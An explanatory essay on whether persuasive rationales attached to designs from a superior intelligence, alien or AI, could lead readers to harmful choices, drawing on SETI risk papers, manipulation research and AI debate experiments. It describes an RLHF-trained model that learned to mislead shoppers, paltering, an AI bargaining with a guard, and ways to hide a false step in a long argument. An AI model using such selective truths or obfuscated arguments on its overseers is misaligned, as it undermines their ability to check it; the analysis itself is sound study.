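# Persuasive Explanations from a Superior Intelligence: Can Reading the Case for a Design Lead to Harm?

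## What is the concern about explanations that come with a design?

People may someday receive a design from a superior intelligence, one that reasons far better than they do in the fields the design draws on. A design is any set of instructions for making something, such as a machine, a molecule, a computer program or a policy. The sender could be an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that people built and asked for help, or it could be alien. Astronomers have listened for artificial radio signals since 1960 in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), and such a signal could carry instructions. Either kind of sender may well attach a rationale explaining how the design works, why it is safe and why the recipients should build it.

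The design itself might be dangerous, since the program could be a virus or the machine a bomb. The explanation is a separate concern because its readers must base a decision on it, they reason less well than its author, and the author chose what to include. Reading it might therefore lead them to a harmful choice even if no computer ever runs the author's code.

Suppose a message describes a compact energy source. It includes drawings of a device about the size of a shipping container, with dimensions and materials. It also includes a derivation that starts from equations every physicist accepts and arrives, hundreds of pages later, at a reaction nobody on Earth has observed. Finally, it describes the benefits: enough electricity from each unit for a large town, no smoke, and no fuel for countries to fight over. Physicists work through the derivation and find no mistake. They can follow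 each line, but they could not have written it, and they do not know whether it leaves anything out. Their government now has to decide whether to build the device.

### Three routes to harm

The message could hurt its recipients through a computer. If it contains a program, or is compressed and needs a program to unpack it, somebody's computer will run instructions that a stranger wrote. Reading the message on paper avoids this risk. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, point out that any harm from a printed message must come from its meaning.

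It could also hurt them through the device. Engineers might build the energy source as drawn, only for it to fail unexpectedly or to work perfectly for a purpose the sender never mentioned. In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Turchin imagines an especially crude version, in which a recipe for getting energy out of compressed plutonium has planetary consequences.

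Finally, people could read the rationale, believe it and choose badly. This is the route that matters here, and it often ends with people building the harmful device. Somebody has to approve the funding, clear the site and authorize the tests, and each of these people needs a reason. Turchin's list of the likely parts of a hostile message includes "bait", an explanation of why humans should build the machine the message describes.

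The explanation affects how people build the design as well as whether they build it. If the sender writes that the reaction starts only above a certain size, engineers who believe it will skip the tabletop version, which is their easiest chance to find out that something is wrong. If the sender describes one component as a simple heat shield, people will probably study that component last.

An explanation can also cause harm without a working device. A government might find the promised benefits so attractive that it closes its power stations before the first unit runs, then discover that the energy source is impossible. Or a passage in the derivation might seem to prove that the containment buildings around existing nuclear reactors serve no purpose, so operators stop maintaining them. Turchin notes that even an alien message warning against some dangerous class of experiments might be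 a trick to deprive humanity of a technology.

Ordinary texts already turn people away from protective measures. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand examined what Facebook users saw about COVID-19 vaccines after the American rollout began. They compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged posts that still implied the vaccines were harmful, such as a story about a young, healthy person who died after a vaccination. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on their research, the unflagged posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, and the flagged ones by 0.05 points. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a single view of a flagged post had the stronger effect, but the unflagged posts did more damage overall because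 far more people saw them.

These figures come from multiplying a post's persuasive effect by its views, so they are estimates of changes in people's intention to get vaccinated, not of missed vaccinations. No single author planned the result, either. But reach would also matter for an announced message from another star, which would have about as large an audience as any text could.

Fiction explored this situation early, and *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) recounts the main cases. In the BBC serial *A for Andromeda* (1961), by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, a radio signal holds instructions for building a computer, which then gives instructions for making a living being. The humans are suspicious at first, but their greed for the technology overcomes their caution, and the government overrules the scientist who keeps objecting. The film *Species* (1995)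 comes close to the energy-source example. The aliens first send instructions for limitless fuel, which makes them look friendly, and also send the DNA of a killer. In the television series *Pluribus* (2025), scientists make a virus from a sequence they find in a signal, and it joins almost all of humanity into one mind. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), people build a machine without knowing its purpose. Some fear that it is a weapon, but it turns out to be a harmless means of transport. Sagan's characters reassure themselves that aliens would have simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. This argument concerns the senders' motives and provides no evidence about what the machine does, and hostile aliens would have wanted the characters to accept it.

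### Persuasion and manipulation

Some influence on a reader is legitimate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which measured an AI model's influence on more than 10,000 people, defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation according to how the influence works. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the other person free to reflect, so the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens the other person's reasoning by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion falls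 outside this classification because it forcibly restricts a person's choices.

The sender of the energy source could manipulate its readers while getting all the physics right. It could set a deadline for no good reason, or dwell on the wars and famines that await a civilisation without cheap power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists the second of these among common tactics. The manipulator fixes a person's attention on something they fear about the option they were going to choose, and heightens the fear until they change their mind.

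A rationale would probably mix the two. These definitions are based on the framework in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. It gives the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does a harm of process, even when it changes nobody's mind, because it fails to respect the target's ability to deliberate. It does a harm of outcome only if it works and the new belief or action is against the target's interests. In a footnote, they decline to discuss when rational persuasion might cause harm. But that is the difficult case for people holding a design from a superior intelligence, because a rationale made of facts and valid steps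 is the kind they would most want to trust.

El-Sayed and colleagues argue briefly that rational persuasion can lead to harm when the person being persuaded lacks important information. For example, someone might hear good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. They act reasonably on everything they know, but the child falls ill.

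### How true statements can lead to a harmful choice

Whether to build the energy source depends on all the relevant facts, but the rationale supplies only some of them. Suppose seven facts favour building it and three count against it. One of the three, that the device starts to leak radiation after five years, outweighs all the others. A rationale that contains only the seven favourable facts will pass any fact-check, because a check can only test statements that were included. Worse, each successful check makes readers more confident in the whole rationale. Readers go wrong when they treat the seven facts as a fair sample of all ten.

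Researchers on AI deception have several names for misleading people with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of how language models deceive, separates fabrication (producing false content) and omission (withholding relevant truths) from "pragmatic distortion", in which technically true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use the older word paltering for literally true statements that a speaker intends to mislead. In their example, an assistant says that an investment fund has shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which a person who wants to keep someone off a plane tells them about real recent crashes.

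The investor and the traveller can protect themselves by checking public records of the fund's risks and the accident rate for air travel. The recipients of the energy source have no such records. If the physics is new to them, they can learn about it only from the sender until they have done their own experiments.

The sender doesn't have to wish them ill, either. Alien engineers whose bodies tolerate the radiation might leave it out because it never mattered to them, as in the example of the allergic child but on a larger scale. A benevolent sender might know of the leak but omit it, believing that humans would exaggerate the danger, to help them reach the decision it considers right. A hostile sender would omit it too. Under the definitions above, the ignorant sender persuades rationally, while the benevolent and hostile senders manipulate. All three could send identical texts, so a reader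 who has only the text cannot tell which of them wrote it.

This problem overlaps with, but differs from, what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines the term as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A correct recipe for a weapon is an information hazard even if it persuades nobody, because people who already want to use the weapon can then make it. The readers of the rationale, however, want no harm and would decline the energy source if they knew about the leak.

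Engineers are not necessarily safer with the drawings alone, because they then have little to test except the finished device. A derivation includes specific claims, any of which an experiment might contradict.

### Two kinds of sender

An alien and an AI could write the same rationale for the same energy source, but its recipients would be in very different positions.

The two senders may have different information about their readers. An alien civilisation that has never encountered humans can count on shared mathematics and physics, but would have to guess what people fear, whom they trust and how they respond to flattery. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of advertising, preaching and political argument.

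An AI can also hold a conversation, whereas a radio transmission is a fixed text that cannot adapt to its reader or answer questions. The signal in *Pluribus* comes from Kepler-22, a real planetary system about 600 light years away, so the answer to a question sent there would take about 1,200 years to arrive. An AI replies in seconds. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that a system can adjust its manipulation to what the user has just written, and that over a long exchange it can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. But recipients who can ask questions can ask about the leak.

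The last difference is that nobody on Earth shaped the aliens, whereas AI developers choose how to train their systems and can test them on problems whose answers they already know. This is an advantage, but training can also make a system less candid. Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to study the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. When the small open model Llama-3-8b had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it said the product had it in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers' estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggest that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. Paltering (misleading people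 with true statements) also became more frequent and more harmful. Results from one small model in a simulated shop can't be used to estimate how often a frontier system would mislead people, but they show that an AI can learn to do so without anyone intending it.

The alien and the AI do not always differ in these ways. An alien civilisation that had picked up Earth's television broadcasts would know something about its audience. Hippke and Learned consider an alien message with an AI attached that learns its readers' language and answers their questions on the spot. A government committee that reads a printed report by an AI, with no access to the system that wrote it, has only a static message, though one whose author knows a great deal about people.

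## Can a message do harm if nobody runs its code?

The academic debate about dangerous signals began with a worry about computers. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, compared signals from space with microbes from space and proposed that SETI researchers decontaminate whatever they receive. He published a second paper in 2006, which Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) summarises. He argued that a civilisation could use few resources to send so much data that nobody could work out its purpose. He estimated that an education up to graduate school would take 1 to 10 gigabytes.

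Few critics were impressed. Schneier's *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* treated the idea as a film plot. According to SC Media's *ET could hack internet*, the astronomer Seth Shostak replied that SETI radio experiments averaged the signals they received, which erased any detailed content. But averaging gives protection only at the first detection, because once astronomers know where to look, they can observe again with equipment that records every bit.

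The fullest reply came from Marcus Leech, a radio amateur who observed for the SETI League. His *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* works out what an alien would have to guess to infect a computer it had never seen. The usual attack is a buffer overrun. A program sets aside a block of memory for incoming data, and if it fails to check the length, the excess spills into neighbouring memory. There it can overwrite the address of the computer's next instruction, so that the computer jumps to the attacker's code. Human hackers manage this by studying the target program or by probing it and watching how it responds, but an alien transmitting in one direction across many light years can do neither.

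Leech generously assumed the alien knew that human computers are binary, group their bits in eights and use 32-bit addresses. That still left about 10⁸ possible memory layouts and 10⁹ possible addresses, so a single attempt had a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of redirecting the computer. Sending every variant would take about 80 million years. The alien would also need a working virus in an unknown instruction set. Of roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences 800 bytes long, Leech guessed that a billion might spread and do damage. That made the overall chance per attempt about 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁸. Several of these inputs are guesses, but he could be wrong by a factor of a trillion without affecting the conclusion. A reader of Centauri Dreams added that if a signal did infect a computer, that would be strong evidence that somebody on Earth had written it.

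Turchin also finds an unaided infection implausible, but thinks the aliens could easily get help from humans. The aliens could describe a computer of their own instead of guessing how human computers work. A Turing machine, the simplest kind of general-purpose computer, needs only a handful of commands, and people have built one from Lego. A message could define such a machine in a few diagrams and supply a program for it. Programmers on Earth would simulate the machine within days, so Leech's odds would no longer apply.

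However, somebody would have to want to do this, so the sender would have to persuade people to help, and persuasion works just as well for a design that contains no code.

### Messages on paper

Hippke and Learned sort messages by whether people need a computer to read them. Their example of a simple message comes from the SETI Decrypt Challenge, a public decoding contest. It is a string of 1,902,341 bits that forms black-and-white images. Its length is a product of prime numbers, which limits the ways to arrange the bits in a rectangle and helps readers find the right one. People could then print the images and study them by hand.

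They do not think this is practical for a message full of large diagrams, equations and algorithms. If the message were compressed, nobody could carry out by hand the billions of instructions needed to decompress it. Even a typesetting system for mathematics can be a full programming language, so a file that looks like a page of equations could contain a virus. They conclude that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty.

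"Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible" says very little about the harm that the meaning of a simple message could do. It gives two examples, neither of which gives people a reason to build anything. One is a threat to make the Sun explode tomorrow, which could cause panic whether or not it was true. The other is a longer text that might demoralise a culture, and here the paper cites a debate over whether the Bible destroyed the Roman Empire.

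Their first tempting offer is in the header of a complex message, which presents the senders as friends and invites people to run an attached AI that serves as a "galactic library". This is a short rationale, but it recommends running code. The other offers come from the AI itself, once it is running on an isolated computer on the Moon. It offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, though the cure might consist of blueprints for nanobots that nobody understands. At night it tells a guard whose daughter is dying that it can save her in return for something small. These later offers depend on conversation, since the AI has to find out what the guard wants and be able to withhold it.

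A printed message could not bargain like this, but it could still contain the nanobot blueprints and an account of the disease they cure. The recipients would then have to decide whether to build and release something they do not understand, the same question Hippke and Learned put to the AI's keepers. Screening only for executable code would let this message through.

Hippke and Learned think the overall risk is very small and the potential benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

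### The parts of a hostile message

Turchin describes an attack in five parts. The first is a beacon, perhaps a star with obviously artificial structures around it, visible to astronomers from very far away. It draws their telescopes to a weaker transmitter nearby that sends the content. The second is a language primer made of pictures, sent line by line as in early television. It could show electronic components beside their symbols, because any civilisation that can receive radio already knows such parts. The third is the bait, an explanation of why the recipients should build a computer. The fourth is a set of plans for the computer, drawn in the primer's symbols, and the fifth is the program.

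Turchin considers the program the only essential part, since the others exist to get people to run it. But the beacon, primer and bait could just as well introduce a reactor or a molecule. The bait is a rationale in the sense used here, and Turchin sketches four kinds:

- **Humanitarian aid.** The senders openly say that the program is an AI, and call it a gift that will solve humanity's medical and energy problems. They lie about its goals.
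- **Absolute power.** They promise the recipients power over other recipients, so that each group hurries to finish first.
- **Unknown threat.** They warn of an enemy civilisation and invite humanity into a protective "Galactic Alliance". To join, people must build an installation from the enclosed plans.
- **Galactic internet.** They offer access to vast databases, for which people need a more powerful receiver that includes computers.

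The first three also give people a reason to hurry. If the gift is real, patients die during every month of testing. If a rival may build the machine first, or an enemy is on its way, caution looks like the dangerous choice. The fourth makes the machine sound like ordinary equipment, so people might not think to test it very hard.

A sender could devise any of the four baits without knowing much about humans. Illness, rivalry, fear of attack and curiosity are probably common among species that build radio telescopes, and Turchin adds that a sender that had already carried out many successful attacks would know what typical civilisations respond to. The recipients also cannot see the enemy or the network for themselves. Turchin concedes that any of the four offers might be genuine.

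The number of people a bait must persuade depends on the design. If tens of thousands of people have a copy of an alien program, Turchin expects someone to run it, if only out of curiosity. A machine the size of a power station needs money, land and a large workforce, so its rationale has to convince institutions, including people whose job is to object. This makes a costly design safer than a program, though a government that fears its rivals may overrule the objectors.

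### A false recipe and a false warning

Two of Turchin's cases need no code. One is the recipe for getting energy from compressed plutonium, which actually destroys the planet. The recipe as it stands would not fool a physicist, who would expect an explosion large enough to destroy a city, because rapid compression of plutonium is how an atomic bomb works.

In a better version of the trick, the rationale could explain the explosion correctly and include a sound design for containing it, leaving out only some further effect that human physics does not predict. Physicists would check the part they understood and find it accurate, and the sender would seem concerned for their safety. A small trial might mislead them further, even if the sender did not lie about how much material a chain reaction needs. A test with a few grams would fall below that minimum and pass without incident, whatever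 happened at full scale.

The other case is a false warning, such as a claim that experiments with a certain particle could blow up the planet. Readers who obey it lose whatever technology the particle would have made possible, so the sender may have crippled a future competitor without getting anyone to build anything.

A false warning can lead people to give up a technology even if they barely believe the warning. Suppose they give it a probability *p* of being true, value the technology at *B*, and count the destruction of the planet as a loss *L*. If they simply compare expected losses, they will abstain whenever *pL* is greater than *B*. If they consider losing the planet a million times worse than losing the technology, any probability above one in a million is enough. They cannot test the warning by experiment, because the experiment is what they have been warned against.

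Physicists can sometimes judge an experiment's risk from similar events in nature. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. They would have no such reassurance about a particle that does not occur naturally.

The plutonium recipe can do its damage if just one group with enough material believes it. The false warning works only if every laboratory on Earth heeds it for as long as the sender wants the technology suppressed, since a single successful experiment would expose it. Secrecy about the signal would therefore make the recipe less dangerous, but it could protect the false warning from the people most likely to disprove it.

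### Would hostile messages outnumber honest ones?

Turchin argues that even one hostile civilisation could fill the sky with copies of a message that takes over its recipients and makes them retransmit it, because the message would spread like a virus. The argument does not assume that most aliens are hostile. Turchin estimates that humanity spends less than a million dollars on sending messages to the stars, about one hundred-millionth of its resources. An infected civilisation would put a large share of its resources into transmission, as organisms do into reproduction, and would send about ten million times as many signals as an uninfected one.

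If a fraction *h* of civilisations is infected, and each of those sends *r* times as many signals as a healthy one, then hostile signals make up *hr* / (*hr* + 1 − *h*) of the total. In Turchin's headline case, there is one infected civilisation for every ten million healthy ones and *r* is ten million, so humanity is as likely to pick up a hostile signal as an honest one.

The result depends heavily on *r*, and the only evidence for *r* is the current budget of one young civilisation. Turchin says that more advanced civilisations are unlikely to spend a much larger proportion, but gives no reason. If they devote one part in 100,000 of their resources to broadcasting and infected civilisations devote a tenth, *r* falls to 10,000 and only about one signal in a thousand is hostile. Elsewhere Turchin imagines altruistic aliens who want to save young civilisations from destroying themselves,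 and these aliens would have good reason to transmit as heavily as infected ones.

The argument also works only if starships are slow, since otherwise the senders would arrive soon after their signals. If ships and signals set out together and the ships travel at half the speed of light, the signals have at any moment reached eight times the volume of space that the ships have. In seven-eighths of the space the signals have reached, people could hear the senders before meeting them. At 90% of the speed of light, the fraction falls to 27%, and at 99% to 3%.

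Victims must also be fairly common. Turchin thinks a civilisation is vulnerable only between inventing the radio telescope and building its own advanced AI, a period of perhaps a few decades. New civilisations must keep entering this stage, but most must die out before they become expansionist. Otherwise, the nearest attacker would be close enough to travel to its victims. Turchin admits that such combinations of conditions are not very probable and that the risk "may be regarded as minor".

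The lack of any detected message is further evidence against the argument. Turchin notes that competition between viral messages should favour the strongest signals, so people might see many of them from different sources, but they do not. A civilisation that had spread across galaxies might also be visible itself, and one that wanted attention could make a beacon bright enough for ordinary sky surveys to find. Perhaps the senders hide from civilisations that are not yet ready. Astronomers who received an alien program in 1932 would have had decades to study it before anyone could run it, so an attacker might prefer to wait until its targets had computers. This explanation works less well for a rationale without code, because readers in 1932 could have followed a recipe or obeyed a warning.

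One informal estimate gives a 99% chance that at least one objection of this kind makes the danger minimal. If none does, it gives a 10–20% chance that listening for signals will directly cause human extinction in the next thousand years. Together, these imply an overall risk of 0.1–0.2%, a figure its author calls highly non-robust. This risk includes every sort of dangerous message, including alien AI, so rationales without code can account for only part of it.

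Turchin's selection argument gives little support to either of the cases without code. The plutonium message destroys its readers before they can pass it on, and Turchin rates it less probable for this reason. The false warning leaves its readers alive but gives them no reason to repeat it, unless it also urges them to warn others. It would then be a chain letter, which needs only readers who believe it and have a transmitter. But selection favours messages that spread, whether or not they do harm. A chain letter that left its readers prosperous could keep them transmitting for much longer than one that ruined them.

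### Easier ways to attack

Sagan's characters in *Contact* reassured themselves that hostile aliens would have simpler weapons than a message. Leech similarly remarks that beings vastly cleverer than humans would find better ways to amuse themselves than breaking into a neighbour's computers.

The objection holds for senders who can reach Earth or hit it with something. For anyone else, a message may be the only weapon. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 6,000 years to travel the 600 light years from Kepler-22 to Earth, whereas a signal takes 600 years and needs no fuel for slowing down. Hippke and Learned point out that a malicious message also takes far fewer resources than a fleet of battleships. The sender does not need to know that Earth is inhabited, since one broadcast can reach every listener in its path.

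The objection is even weaker when applied to an AI on Earth whose developers let it produce only text. Such an AI might be able to do great damage with other means, but it has no access to them.

### Would anyone understand the message?

The more serious difficulty is that an alien rationale might be unintelligible. Even humans have trouble writing messages that other humans can decode. The Arecibo message of 1974 used 1,679 bits to form simple pictures, including a human figure. According to Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?*, its composer, Frank Drake, gave it to his colleagues to interpret for fun, and none of them succeeded. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) recounts that an electronics engineer found another of Drake's practice messages in a magazine for amateur codebreakers and solved it about a year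 after Drake's colleagues had received it.

The largest test so far is A Sign in Space, an art project led by Daniela de Paulis. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message, and three observatories on Earth recorded it. Volunteers started with 4.8 gigabytes of data describing the radio wave. They found an unusual packet among the spacecraft's routine transmissions and removed its layers of encoding, which left an 8.2-kilobyte picture of white dots in five clusters. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 people did this within ten days.

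They then spent about a year trying to work out what the dots were. People tried reading them as a star map, Morse code and braille, and folded them into origami. One software engineer noticed a recurring pattern among the brightest pixels and concluded that it was a system for counting from one to five. In June 2024 Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, sent in the solution. They had run simulations for days, discovered that the message contained movement, and obtained a diagram of five amino acids. ESA leaves open whether the imaginary aliens meant it as a peaceful message or a recipe for destruction.

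In some respects, this was a harder test than a hostile sender would set. De Paulis and her collaborators wanted the message to look as unhuman as possible and to invite many interpretations, whereas a sender promoting a design wants its readers to understand. In *Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009), Busch wrote a 75-kilobit message in a code meant to be easy to interpret, and Reddick deciphered it accurately without being told how the code worked. But both of them were human, as was everyone behind A Sign in Space. Its volunteers also knew when the signal would arrive and that somebody on Earth knew the answer.

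A rationale is harder to convey than a design. Pictures can show the shape of a part and where it goes, but "only if", "never" and "because" are much harder to draw, and a safety argument is full of such words. People might therefore learn how to build an alien device well before they could read the conditions for using it safely. This would make it harder for a hostile sender to persuade them, but it could also make an honest sender's message dangerous.

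### When the decoder fills the gaps

Recipients today would almost certainly ask AI systems to help. During A Sign in Space, one volunteer used ChatGPT to work backwards from what a suitable first-contact message might contain. The astronomer Michael Garrett, who led the 2026 revision of SETI's Declaration of Principles, sees a danger in relying on such tools. In *Beyond the Beacon* (2026), he distinguishes finding structure in a signal, which machine learning already does well, from working out what the signal means. A system trained only on human languages, mathematics and images may impose familiar interpretations on unfamiliar data. Its output could be fluent and coherent but wrong, because it would reflect the system's training more than the signal.

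*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) provides a well-measured example from speech recognition. Researchers gave Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, recordings that contained no speech, and it produced text in 40.3% of 301,317 runs. Two-thirds of these false transcripts matched one of 1,270 recurring outputs, which suggests that the model was defaulting to stock phrases.

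Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, asked whether such models have any internal sign that there is nothing to transcribe. A small version of Whisper wrote words for 96.2% of a deliberately difficult set of 630 clips without speech. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal state could tell these clips from real speech almost perfectly, so the model had information that it did not use. When the researchers raised the model's score for ending the transcript immediately, false output fell to 24.3%, but the model also returned nothing for 7.4% of clips with speech. A stronger, trained version of this change cut false output to 0.2% but left 67.7% of clips with speech blank.

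A separate detector that first checked for speech did much better, with 1.3% false output while rejecting at most a tenth of the real speech. Engineers can build such a detector because they have plenty of recordings and know which contain speech. Nobody has a collection of alien messages for tuning a similar check.

A closer parallel comes from AI agents that invent their own signals while cooperating on a task. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) reports an attempt to translate such signals, which referred to images, into English without a dictionary or paired examples. The translations were coherent and better than those of random signals, but some described several features of an image correctly and then ended with unrelated ones. The researchers could spot these errors because they had the images. Recipients of an alien message would have only a plausible sentence,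 and its correct beginning would make them more likely to believe the end.

The recipients' own tools could write part of the rationale. Suppose the message about the energy source includes a passage on the radiation leak that the decoder cannot interpret. Human technical manuals often contain maintenance schedules at about that point, so the decoder inserts one. The readers then never learn of the leak, even though the sender honestly described it. A language model would also fill the gaps in prose that people find clear and reassuring, because it has been trained on a vast amount of human persuasion. It could therefore make the message more persuasive even if the alien who sent it knew nothing about humans.

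Comparing several decoders would catch some of these errors, but not those the decoders share, and models trained on much the same human text may well make the same wrong guess. One volunteer in A Sign in Space followed a stricter rule that every operation on the data should come from instructions already found in the message, because otherwise a decoder is only rearranging letters to make a new word. An AI system that cannot show where each step came from would fail this test. Even if a decoding passes, Garrett expects that a genuine message could have more than one coherent interpretation. Experiments could decide between interpretations that make different claims about nature, but he warns that this might take years, while people would be under pressure to act on the interpretation they had.

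## What does a convincing explanation prove when its author may be hostile?

The physicists who studied the energy source found no mistake in its derivation. How much this should reassure them depends on how often a hostile sender could have written an equally convincing one. If a hostile sender would usually have failed, the derivation is good evidence that the design is safe. But if a hostile sender would have succeeded as often as an honest one, the physicists have learned nothing about safety by being convinced.

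Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. Readers start with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence. They express it as odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The result is the posterior, their revised probability, also expressed as odds.

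Suppose the prior probability that the sender is benign is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a benign sender produces a convincing rationale with probability 0.9 rather than 1, because some subjects are hard to explain. If a hostile sender produces one with probability 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a convincing rationale raises the odds to 40.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.976. If a hostile sender also produces one with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the probability that the sender is benign stays at 0.9.

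| Chance that a hostile sender writes a convincing rationale | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the sender is benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.976 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.890 |

In the last row, the hostile sender never fails and the benign one sometimes does, so a convincing rationale counts slightly against its author.

Even a 0.976 probability that the sender is honest may not justify building the device. If people simply compare expected gains and losses, odds of 40.5 to 1 justify building it only if the possible harm is less than 40.5 times the benefit. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, they need odds of 1,000 to 1. Reaching those odds from 9 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of about 111, so a hostile sender's attempts at a convincing rationale would have to fail more than 99% of the time. Someone who accepted Turchin's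 argument that hostile signals may be as common as honest ones would start with a prior of 0.5, and the same rationale would raise it only to 0.82.

These figures describe the sender's motives, but a benign sender can still send a dangerous design. The alien engineers who never thought to mention the radiation leak would write the same rationale whether or not their device was safe for humans, so the likelihood ratio for that kind of danger is 1 even when the author is honest.

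### How a rationale can mislead when every step looks right

The simplest method is to leave things out, as in the rationale for the energy source, which gave seven favourable facts and omitted the leak. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can choose which to say, and mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If buyers treated each such fact as though they had come across it themselves, an arguer with enough facts to choose from could make them believe anything.

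Yudkowsky argues that listeners should consider both a fact and why the arguer mentioned it. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had promised to report those three flips whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads is now 0.89. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 0.06. If the speaker wanted the coin to seem biased towards heads and picked three heads at random to report, listeners learn only that there were at least three heads, and the probability is 0.59.

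The physicists are worse off than these listeners because they do not know how the sender chose its facts or how many it had to choose from.

A sender can also choose among arguments. Suppose a false argument for the energy source's safety convinces the physicists only once in 1,000 tries. A superior intelligence could write 1,000 such arguments and send only one that these readers will accept. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one argument passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Readers who forgot about the unsent arguments would use a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 and raise their probability that the source is safe from 0.9 to 0.9999. The correct ratio is 0.9 / 0.63, or about 1.4, which raises it only to 0.93.

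*The Face Value of Arguments With and Without Manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2020) considers a similar problem in economics. A sender wants to persuade someone with a surprising result and can get one either by manipulation or by experimenting repeatedly in private. The receiver sees the result but not the search that produced it.

The sender can exploit its unsent arguments only if it can tell which one will work. An alien that has never encountered humans would have to guess. An AI could test its arguments on a simulated physicist, and its developers might accidentally do the selecting for it by training it to write explanations that people approve of. The 63% figure also depends on the tries being independent. If all 1,000 arguments violate conservation of energy, and the physicists always check for that, writing more of them will not help.

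A long argument can hide a flaw even from its author. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments on debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In the experiments, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. The honest debater then could not win as intended, by showing the judge where the argument went wrong.

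The paper illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows that it is not prime. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater insists that it is prime, names some number *X*, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none between *X* and its square root. One of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can then keep dividing each range in two. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and all but one are true.

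Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false conclusion *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can defend each with another pair built the same way, and repeat this until any particular step is almost certainly true.

Spot checks reveal very little about an argument like this. Suppose it has 1,024 steps, one of them is false, and readers check 100 at random. They have less than a 10% chance of finding the false step. If all 100 steps are correct, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, which raises a prior of 0.9 that the argument is sound to 0.91.

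Barnes and Christiano found no obvious way to tell these arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments in their physics debates were also long, with many steps where an error could have ruined them. They conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. The derivation of the energy source is not robust, because each page depends on the one before. The physicists therefore have to check all of it and be able to recognise the false step when they reach it. Questioning the sender might not help, since it may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong.

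Finally, the stated reasons may have nothing to do with why the sender chose the design. In an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts the clever arguer, whose conclusion depends only on which owner paid more, with a curious inquirer who examines the box before writing down a conclusion. If the box had looked different, the inquirer would have written something else.

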